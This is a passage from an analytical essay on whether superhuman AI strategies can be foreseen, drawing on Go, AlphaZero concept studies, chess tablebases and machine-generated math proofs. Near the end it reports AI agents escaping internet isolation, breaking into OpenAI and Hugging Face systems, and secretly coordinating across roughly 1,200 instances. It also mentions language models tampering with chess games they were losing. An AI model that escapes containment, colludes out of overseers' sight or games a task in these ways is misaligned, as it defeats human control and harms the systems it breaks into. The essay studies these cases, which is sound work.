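The timing does not fit AlphaGo so well. Cerioli and colleagues note that the increase began around the time of early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. But no program beat a professional in an even game on the full board until AlphaGo did in 2015, so it is hard to see what professionals would have learned from programs in 2008. Something else may have started the trend, and superhuman engines may have added to it later.

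Copying could also account for part of the rise. DeepMind points out that AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion leaves the corner unsettled. A professional who memorized this opening would have another unsettled corner to deal with, and probably a more tense game, without understanding why the engine plays it.

There is less evidence for what the paper's title implies, that humans have learned to handle these positions, than for the rise in tension. Cerioli and colleagues count a move as an error if it loses more than 3 points by KataGo's estimate. While the result was still open, professionals since 2016 made errors on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament programs. The professionals' rate was close to zero in the opening and approached 15% around moves 170 to 190. These figures don't include earlier professionals, so they can't show whether today's players handle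 complicated positions better than their predecessors would have. They suggest that professionals have adopted a style that they still play less accurately than programs do.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program's moves would be much harder to explain if the program judged positions by features that had nothing in common with human ideas. AlphaZero is a good case for checking whether programs do this, because it learned chess without seeing a human game.

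McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in its network. They took positions from human games and ran them through the network, which processes a position in 20 main layers and produces 16,384 numbers at each. They then tried to predict a human concept, such as the safety of the king, from a weighted sum of these numbers. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so the prediction had to rely on a small part of the network. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored the prediction on new positions with

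r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the predicted value and c̄ is the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Many concepts were easy to predict. Predictions of Stockfish 8's overall evaluation, which combines many features chosen by human programmers, reached an r² above 0.75 halfway through the trained network. Predictions of whether the opponent was threatening checkmate also worked well. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) stresses that AlphaZero's training never rewarded it for playing or processing positions like a human.

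In the most extreme cases where the prediction favored White more than Stockfish did, White could always capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues give an ordinary explanation for this seemingly alien judgment. Stockfish can leave captures to its search, which looks further ahead during exchanges, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them in its own evaluation. Other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the bishop's color, were hard to predict at any layer. AlphaZero may not use them, or the method may have missed them because its penalty makes information spread over many squares harder to detect.

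These results show that AlphaZero and human players share some concepts, but they provide much less evidence about whether human concepts are enough to explain AlphaZero's play. The method can only find concepts that somebody has already defined, so it would miss any that are unique to AlphaZero. Even an r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. The measurements are also correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so the network might contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move.

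### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans do not have, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it had looked at and rejected. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred the chosen line because it contained more of some concept, or in some cases less. They then looked for a direction v in the network's numbers that separated the two:

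v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ stands for the network's numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Among all the directions that satisfied this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which favors simple concepts.

This produced far too many candidates, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero's network could learn. The weaker network trained on positions that illustrated the concept, then had to choose moves in other positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that positions from AlphaZero's games could express better than positions from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

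The students were Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The grandmaster looked for the best move in each position.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again, now with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations.
3. The grandmaster looked for the best move in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

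An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper doesn't say which result belongs to whom.

| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 out of 52 after. By a rough calculation that treats the puzzles as independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only a few percent of the time. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

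In one of the successful lessons, the grandmaster had moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated to the natural square. The detour weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Players already knew about provoking a pawn, but the sacrifice was not for an immediate attack, and White continued developing pieces after it. The grandmaster called the move clever after seeing the calculations. The same player's score on this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

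The results were weaker for a concept about valuing space over material. In the first phase, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move but missed the quiet queen move in the same plan. In a new position in the third phase, the grandmaster considered but rejected AlphaZero's move because of a rook move that seemed to keep Black's extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, which continued two moves further, the rook was badly placed. Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

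These rejected moves are probably the closest the study comes to the test for strong uncontainability. The grandmaster evaluated the right move without help and judged another to be better. The comments from the second phase seem to be evidence against strong uncontainability, since the grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "very nice" or "very interesting". But by then they knew that the moves came from AlphaZero. None of these studies ran a blind version, in which grandmasters would try to tell AlphaZero's moves from plausible bad ones, both with and without the calculations.

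The study also had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues did check that positions illustrating a concept worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the weaker network. A grandmaster who had seen a dozen of AlphaZero's answers might do better on the next dozen just by learning that the answer tends to be a quiet, unnatural-looking move. The grandmasters' improvement therefore shows that they learned something they could apply to new positions, but not necessarily the concepts in the lessons.

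Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's additional knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". This is reasonable for the concepts they taught, but the filters had selected those concepts for being teachable. Some of the discarded 97.6% were probably useless or applied to only one position. Others may have been good ideas that neither a weaker network nor a human could easily learn. The study removed any such ideas at the start, so it cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

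### From "understood later" to "foreseeable"

One reply to the argument from surprising moves is that an idea people can learn must have been within human reach all along. The grandmasters had no engine to help them in the last phase, and professional Go players now find better moves on their own in tournament games. They learned to do this from examples and needed no additional intelligence.

The reply is right that these ideas were not beyond human understanding, but people can also learn how an air conditioner works. A visitor from the tenth century could presumably understand one after enough physics lessons. The machine illustrates strong uncontainability because the visitor lacks that knowledge when they have to judge the blueprint. So the fact that players later understood a strategy cannot refute the claim that it was strongly uncontainable when it first appeared. It does count against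 the more extreme claim that we could never understand superhuman players' ideas, whatever anyone told us, just as a chimpanzee could never understand an air conditioner. Some chess endgames fit that claim better, because people still struggle to explain perfect play in them.

The evidence from Go supports the view that the AI's ideas were "within human reach" in the sense that people could understand them once shown them, but it gives little support to the view that people would have found them by themselves. Professionals had strong reasons to look for better openings throughout the 66 years in which Shin and colleagues found almost no improvement. They might have found these ideas eventually, but nothing in the trend before 2016 suggests that they were about to.

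Seeing a superhuman program play did not noticeably improve professionals' own play either. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on engines and elite players, cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professional Go moves stayed roughly level until a free engine appeared in early 2017. By then, AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public for about a year, and professionals had studied them closely. After the engine appeared, move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

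The same review describes a natural experiment that supports this. Go players with access to the new engine improved significantly, while those serving in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not. The comparison is imperfect because army life may have reduced their training in other ways. But the result fits the timing, and it suggests that professionals learned mainly by checking positions they chose with an engine and getting quick corrections.

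Whether better preparation would have helped the experts of 2016 thus depends on the kind of preparation. The professionals in Seoul would probably have considered the fifth-line shoulder hit a normal candidate move if they had practiced with KataGo for two years, but they would probably have kept rejecting it if they had only human books and human opponents. With KataGo, much of their foresight would have come from a program at least as strong as the one they were trying to predict, which is the same exception to Vinge's principle as running a copy of that program.

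People who study with engines have learned only part of what the engines can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that serious players now use engines everywhere for teaching and for reviewing their games. Professionals can now explain many of the moves that shocked their predecessors, but they would still lose practically every game against AlphaGo Zero. Beheim notes that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's was 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it.

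Some of their explanations may also be wrong. An expert who knows that a move won can nearly always find a reason for it. Explanations that seem sound when judged by one program can fail when judged by the next. According to Gobet and Sala, the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later, so a player who had learned to justify all of the earlier version's moves would have been justifying some inferior ones. Testing an explanation requires using it to predict good moves in new positions. The grandmasters faced such a test in the third phase and still missed more than half.

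Players may also stop looking for explanations if the engine always supplies an answer. Cerioli and colleagues warn that learners can passively copy its output, and they cite research by Choi and colleagues that links engines to less variety in play. This may be compatible with the increase in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because players can depart from established moves earlier than before and still converge on the same new ones.

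All of this learning was possible because a surprise in Go does very little harm. Lee lost the second game and played the same program again two days later under the same rules. Professionals with an engine at home can lose to it a thousand times and study each loss. Understanding a strategy afterwards protects people against its next use only if they can recover from the first.

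## Chess endgames in which perfect play stays unexplained

Nobody can say whether AlphaGo's moves were the best available, but computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. The results are stored in endgame tablebases, each of which covers every position with a given set of pieces. Anyone can look up the best move, but in some endings nobody has managed to explain why it is the best.

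### Working backwards from checkmate

A program that builds a tablebase starts at the end of the game:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Find every position in which White has at least one move to a marked position, and mark it as a win for White.
4. Find every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to wins for White, and mark it as lost for Black.
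5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, getting one move further from checkmate each time, until no new positions turn up.

The program finds wins for Black by the same procedure with the colors reversed, and all remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first.

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black has only a king, on c8. If it is Black's turn, the king can go only to b8 or d8, and the queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. Both of Black's moves lead to marked positions, so step 4 marks this one too. If d is the number of moves White still needs, the table follows two rules:

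- White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d among the positions White can reach
- Black to move: d = the largest d among the positions Black can reach

The example has d = 1. If White's king were still on c5 with White to move, d would be 2.

A tablebase plays perfectly because it is built by working backward from positions where the game has ended, without any estimates. AlphaZero's value network, by contrast, estimates how a position will end. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, traces the mathematical justification for the tablebase method to a 1913 paper by Ernst Zermelo and the computing method to Richard Bellman in 1965.

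The drawback of tablebases is their size. King and queen against king has about 37,000 arrangements, and each further piece multiplies that number by roughly 60. The full set for seven pieces covers about 424 trillion positions. *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by the chess website Lichess, reports that generating the Syzygy version took five months.

### Masters against the table

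In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a table of about four million positions for king and queen against king and rook. In *Human Window on the World* (1985), Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, called this the ultimate in "hammer and tongs" methods. The side with the queen can win from all but a few special positions, and chess masters could ordinarily win with it against any human opponent.

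At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to win against the table's defense. According to Michie's account, quoted by van Emden and Vellino in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, they failed despite many attempts. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defense, but could get no explanation from the program or from Thompson.

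The masters failed even though the winning method was known. The method worked against human defenders, who choose moves that look sensible to humans. The table's defense also included moves that looked wrong to a master, and the masters had no practice against those.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster and the US champion, took up the same challenge against Thompson's chess computer Belle. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) dates it to 1978. The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 50 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. By the usual account, he failed the first time, studied the ending, and captured the rook on his 50th move in a second game. Perfect play never needs more than 31 moves, so he had learned to win the ending but still wasted at least 19 moves.

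Endings with five pieces were harder. Authorities had regarded queen against two bishops as a general draw since 1634, but Thompson's tables showed wins that take up to 71 moves. Players had also wrongly thought that two bishops could not usually beat a knight. Stiller, citing work by Michie and Ivan Bratko, reports that people found the winning procedure quite difficult to understand.

Some long endings are within reach of human analysis. In 1864 Alfred Crosskill claimed that rook and bishop against rook could take more than 50 moves to win, and Thompson's tables confirmed it. The Russian composer Aleksei Troitzky worked out much of the ending of two knights against a pawn by hand, although its longest win takes 115 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn later based endgame manuals on Thompson's tables, which suggests that people can learn at least some useful things from them.

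### Wins of several hundred moves

In 1991 Stiller found a position with rook and knight against two knights in which White needs 243 moves to win a piece safely. Longer wins followed as computers got more powerful.

| Ending | Longest forced win, in moves | Counted until |
|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 31 | White wins the rook or gives checkmate |
| Rook and knight against two knights | 243 | White safely wins a piece |
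| The same ending | 262 | checkmate |
| Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 | White reaches a simpler won ending |
| Queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight | 549 | checkmate |
| Longest reported with eight pieces | 584 | checkmate or a won seven-piece ending |

The 549-move record is slightly misleading because White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult part is the queen and knight ending that follows. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, reported the 584-move win in 2022. According to ChessBase, people had speculated that eight-piece endings might include wins of more than 1,000 moves. The eight-piece tables were incomplete, so a longer win may still be found.

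These wins look different from ordinary endgame play. Without pawns, a player usually makes progress by steadily driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, but White never does this in the 549-move line. White's king visits 52 of the 64 squares. The decisive loss of material comes after move 508, with Black's king on c5, near the center.

According to one much-quoted claim, a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is probably too strong. For example, White's first eight moves in Stiller's 243-move line just bring the king across the board toward Black's king, and any club player could explain them.

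A later passage in the same line also contains a familiar idea. Before White's 135th move, the white rook is on e1 and Black has knights on f6 and f8. The rook goes to f1 and attacks the knight on f6, which jumps to g4. The rook attacks it again from g1, the knight returns to f6, and the rook goes back to e1. Every piece is now where it was before, but it is Black's turn to move. Strong players call this "losing a move" and use it when the side to move would rather pass.

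It is much harder to say why White wants Black to move in that position. Two moves later White puts the knight on h8, in the corner, where a knight is at its worst according to textbooks, and brings it out on move 143. So a grandmaster can follow some short stretches of the line and still not know what White has achieved in a hundred moves.

### The human window

Michie wanted to know why people can follow some correct procedures and not others. He used the term "human window" in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), which argues that learning programs should produce information that their users can understand, and that is also accurate and easy to compute.

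A program that plays an ending perfectly can rely mostly on memory or mostly on calculation. A tablebase is at the memory extreme and needs hardly any calculation. Thompson's four million entries, at 400 to a page, would fill a 10,000-page directory. A person could play from it by looking up each position and making the listed move, but the directory would not include the reasons for the moves.

A program at the other extreme stores only the rules and searches every line to the end. The principle is easy to understand, but no person could carry out the search. If White has 20 moves and Black has 5 replies to each, looking three moves ahead means examining a million lines, and queen against rook can last 31 moves.

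The procedures a person can both understand and carry out lie between these extremes, in a range called the human window. Van Emden and Vellino describe two ways to reach this window for queen against rook. A programmer can start from the table and replace groups of entries with rules, such as "in positions with these features, play this move". Or the programmer can start from the search and divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal and needing only a short search. A goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge would answer the question Berliner and Day wanted to ask.

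For some tasks the window might be empty, because any set of rules short enough to remember would leave too much to calculate.

Michie's concern was practical. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in control of a rolling mill and kept the operators as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the line was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working well. After they learned not to interfere, they failed to intervene when they were needed.

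### An idea or only a long calculation

The unexplained wins might contain ideas that nobody has found yet, or they might just be long chains of moves that happen to work. Guy Haworth, who catalogues these records at the University of Reading, hopes that chess principles can "perhaps" explain the lines.

We cannot tell from a win's length and strangeness whether it has an explanation that experts have missed or no explanation at all. If a game's positions were connected at random, each move would just be an arrow from one numbered position to another. A program could still build a perfect table for this game, as it can for chess endgames. Experts would never understand the longest win in that table, because the connections would follow no pattern.

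Rules of thumb work in chess because neighboring positions are similar and pieces that control many squares are usually useful. This gives some reason to expect patterns even in the long wins, but a pattern can be too weak to help. A rule that picks the right move 90% of the time would pick the wrong one about 24 times over 243 moves. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) says of the 262-move win that in most cases the slightest inaccuracy by White leads to an immediate draw. If that is right, the 90% rule would almost never win.

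Some of the strangeness also comes from how the tables define "best". The best move is the one that leads to the fastest win, even if a slower win would be far easier to explain. Stiller's line ends with the capture of a knight on move 243, although White could have forced checkmate slightly sooner with a check. His table was based on the number of moves until a safe capture, so the capture was perfect play under that definition. Browne's second game shows that a person can win queen against rook by a slower route. There may be a slower, more orderly way to win with rook and knight against two knights, but nobody seems to have found one.

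Superhuman engines do little to explain perfect play in these endgames. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a winning eight-piece position in which a strong engine found the right first move but rated the winning side as only slightly better. An analyst without the eight-piece tablebase might have concluded that there was no win.

### What this means for strong uncontainability

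The long wins seem strongly uncontainable, since experts who saw the moves would not expect them to work. Unlike the tenth-century visitor with the air conditioner, these experts already know all the relevant rules and laws of nature. But whether the wins count as strongly uncontainable depends on what the experts are shown.

A grandmaster who saw only the knight move to h8 would probably reject it, but could check it with the whole table. If an entry gives White a win in 50, one of White's moves must lead to a position in which Black loses in 49, and no move may lead to a faster win. Checking one entry takes a few minutes and doesn't require understanding the plan. The whole table is correct if every entry passes this check.

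Stiller's program worked with 7.7 billion positions for an ending of this size. An expert who checked one a minute without a break would need more than 14,000 years, so in practice the expert has to trust a second program to do the checking. That check gives the expert, who otherwise has only a list of odd moves, good reason to expect the strategy to work, so the strategy is no longer strongly uncontainable.

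If the wins in these endgames contain undiscovered ideas, they are like the strategies that Go professionals learned from engines. People might need years to find the ideas, but a good enough explanation would let them understand the wins. If there are no such ideas, no teacher could explain the wins, which would support the more extreme claim that some winning strategies are permanently beyond human understanding. It would not show that a superior mind had understood something we cannot, because a simple program found these wins by trying every possibility, and its programmers fully understood how it worked.

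The table also shows who will win, so a player who cannot explain a single move still knows the result. Before the table was built, even experts could disagree about the outcome. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian player of the early 1900s, claimed that two knights could not hold out against rook and bishop. Max Euwe, a world champion and mathematician, later gave the rook and bishop excellent winning chances, but Amelung's claim seemed untrue to him. Stiller's program showed that White wins about 95% of the positions.

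Such endings almost never arise, and the record positions are extreme even among them because they were chosen from billions for their length. Most of these long wins would be draws under the fifty-move rule. In 2025, the tables described in Lichess' *Op1* covered only about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but an estimated half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

Stiller mentions one elite game that reached a six-piece ending without pawns, between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov in Tilburg. They played another 50 moves and drew, and it was unclear whether the stronger side had missed a win. Stiller's program later proved that there had been no win.

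## From fixed rules to the open world

The third premise of the argument from surprising moves is that the open world offers far more options than a board game. This is obviously true if it just means there are more things to do. But whether the extra options make a superhuman system's behavior harder to foresee depends on other differences between games and the world, some of which make surprises rarer.

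### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich", relative to human intelligence, if its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if what people know about it doesn't let them easily rule out that some event will happen or that some goal can be reached.

The rules of tic-tac-toe meet neither condition. Chess and Go clearly meet the first but only partly meet the second, because their rules exclude a great deal. Yudkowsky places domains on a scale that runs from the rules of tic-tac-toe, chess and Go up to the human brain, the internet and the real world. A physical game of tic-tac-toe ranks above the rules of Go because it includes the players, the table and everything else in the room.

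He argues that almost every real problem is rich, or could be for all we know, because most things in the world are connected to many other things. His example is trying to win a chess game against a person. The player could choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy them, or make them misremember something. The player could also promise to lose later games in return, offer candy, drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In the most elaborate option, the player turns badly designed circuits into a radio to reach the internet, and a smarter agent eventually rearranges the universe to look like a win. Finally, the player could find any other way to achieve whatever winning was supposed to achieve.

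Yudkowsky's list shows that a real chess game has options that are not chess moves. It is weaker evidence that nobody could list those options in advance, because he listed some of them. Language models have since tampered with chess games they were losing, so the list also works fairly well as a forecast. Only the last item covers options nobody has thought of, and it is as vague as predicting that hide-and-seek agents will "find some way to win".

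Yudkowsky's more precise version of the claim is also more modest. He would give every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports whether statements have proofs in standard set theory. That is a good reason for caution, but most superintelligences could still be containable.

### Four differences between a board and the world

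Real events are harder to foresee than moves in a board game because no set of rules determines the list of possibilities. In Go, the rules determine the legal moves, and a forecast gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, so whatever the program plays has a surprisal. A forecaster of real events has to write the list first, and leaving an event off it in effect gives that event a probability of 0 and an infinite surprisal. Forecasters usually deal with this by reserving some probability for "something else". If they reserve 5%, an unlisted event has a surprisal of only 4.3 bits, but they still don't know what to prepare for.

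A game also comes with a perfect simulator and free trials. AlphaZero and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents each played tens of millions of games or more in training. In most of the world, a system has to rely on an imperfect model and gets few attempts. Suppose a plan has 40 steps and the model is right about each step 95% of the time. The chance that everything goes as planned is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

Strange plans that look brilliant in such a model will therefore usually fail, which makes surprises like those in games rarer. But people also lose a way to discover surprises, because they found box surfing and the falling creatures by watching simulations. The difference between games and the open world also varies by field. Game-like surprises should appear first in areas such as software and mathematical proof, where a program can often check results quickly and with few resources.

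A game has a fixed goal that everyone knows. Outside games, a forecaster may not know what a system is trying to do, and the system may be wrong about what counts as success. Both problems make outcomes harder to forecast, and outcome forecasts were the type that worked best for games.

Finally, losing a game does no harm. This doesn't affect how surprising a strategy is, but it let Go professionals learn from their losses. Outside games, a failure can do too much damage for people to get that chance. Failure can also set back the AI system. A Go program can try a bad move a million times in training without consequence, but a system that fails at a break-in may alert people who then lock it out.

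Mathematics and real computer networks fall at different points between a board and the world at large:

| | Chess or Go | Mathematics | Real computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have a list of the options? | Yes | Only of the rules of proof, not of the ideas | No |
| Are trials cheap? | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Is the goal fixed and known? | Yes | Yes, once somebody states the problem | Not always |
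| What does a failure cost? | Nothing | Mostly the time of whoever checks the proof | Possibly real harm |

### A machine disproof that mathematicians could follow

A mathematical proof is valid if every step follows from earlier ones by accepted rules. The rules don't limit which objects a mathematician may construct in a proof or which branches of mathematics it may draw on.

According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a general-purpose model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns a problem he posed in 1946, which is to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

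Erdős used a square grid. If the points have whole-number coordinates, two of them are √65 apart when their coordinates differ by 1 and 8, or by 4 and 7. Each point well inside the grid has 16 partners at that distance, compared with 4 at distance 1. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns all of these into unit distances. With better choices than 65, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In symbols, for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below

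n^(1+ε)

once *n* is large enough. The model found arrangements of unlimited size that exceed this for some fixed ε. It replaced the grid with points from more complicated number systems. Erdős had kept one number system and drawn on more and more prime numbers, while the model fixed the primes and used a sequence of ever larger number systems.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shortened proof and their reactions to the original. In a worked example, their ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in the field had worked on the problem. In April, Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of ten outstanding Erdős problems. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but not within about a month.

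Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved it. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not claim that this was what had happened.

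Once the experts had seen the model's proof, they followed it without great difficulty and could explain, shorten and generalize it. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, writes that he was soon convinced. Will Sawin then found a simpler version that uses one prime number instead of several. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

### Why nobody had found it

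Bloom lists four conditions for a human to find the counterexample. A good mathematician had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. As an illustration, if each condition independently held for one mathematician in ten, all four would hold for one in 10,000.

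Jacob Tsimerman came close. He had looked for a counterexample with number systems of limited size and had thought of letting the size grow, but he considered that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin explains that the approach looked unpromising because the natural calculation in any single number system gives exactly what Erdős got from the grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help.

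As with move 37, experts knew the ingredients but had reasons to reject the direction. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right specialists would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. If so, better preparation could have removed the surprise. Nobody can test her claim now, and Tsimerman warns in the same collection that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

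Gowers offers a way to measure how far away the experts were. He imagines giving them hints, written as a string of *k* bits, until they can reconstruct the proof in time *t*. Since they could also try every possible string of hints, he suggests a difficulty of roughly

2ᵏ + t.

A 10-bit hint has 1,024 possible values, while a 40-bit hint has about a trillion. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing it from a book of two hints, "prove it" and "disprove it", takes one bit. But Gowers points out that the hint is worth more than one bit, because experts thought the conjecture was probably true. If they had given a disproof a probability of 5%, for example, the hint would have a surprisal of 4.3 bits.

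He guesses that the whole string would be fairly short for this proof, and that AI currently has an advantage on problems of this type. It can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and spend a long time on ideas that will probably fail. He doesn't expect the limitation to last. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports his later view that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year, a speed that surprised him.

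### Hundreds of proofs at once

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more machine results in August, and in September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced results on about one in eleven. Someone who knew that rate could have predicted how many families the release would contain, but not which problems they would address.

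Mathematicians were again surprised. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a human would get an instant Fields Medal for the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

These manuscripts are much less certain to be correct than the May disproof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results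 had a computer-checked proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would also show how selective the release is.

Some of the manuscripts are easier to follow than others. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at cited other mathematicians better than earlier manuscripts had. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

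A manuscript can be unreadable because it is badly written or wrong, rather than beyond human understanding. Nine specialists had worked through a single argument in May, but in October mathematicians faced hundreds at once. Victor Wang, one of the nine, noted that even a somewhat longer argument might have discouraged people from checking the details. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a claim that will take far more effort to check. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

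### What a formal check adds

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, and Lean accepts the proof without extra assumptions, they have very good reason to believe the theorem, even if nobody understands why it is true. The check serves roughly the same purpose as the entry-by-entry check of an endgame tablebase.

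It says much less about the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a small example. They gave a chatbot an argument that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument rested on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the argument they had asked the chatbot to translate is still wrong.

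Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code requires five because it proves the estimate differently. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

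When a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians can trust the result before they understand it, though the explanation they read may differ from the proof the computer checked. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, people can seldom verify results this way.

### Agents that cooperated to beat a test

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as programs and websites. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents were running with reduced safeguards.

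The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

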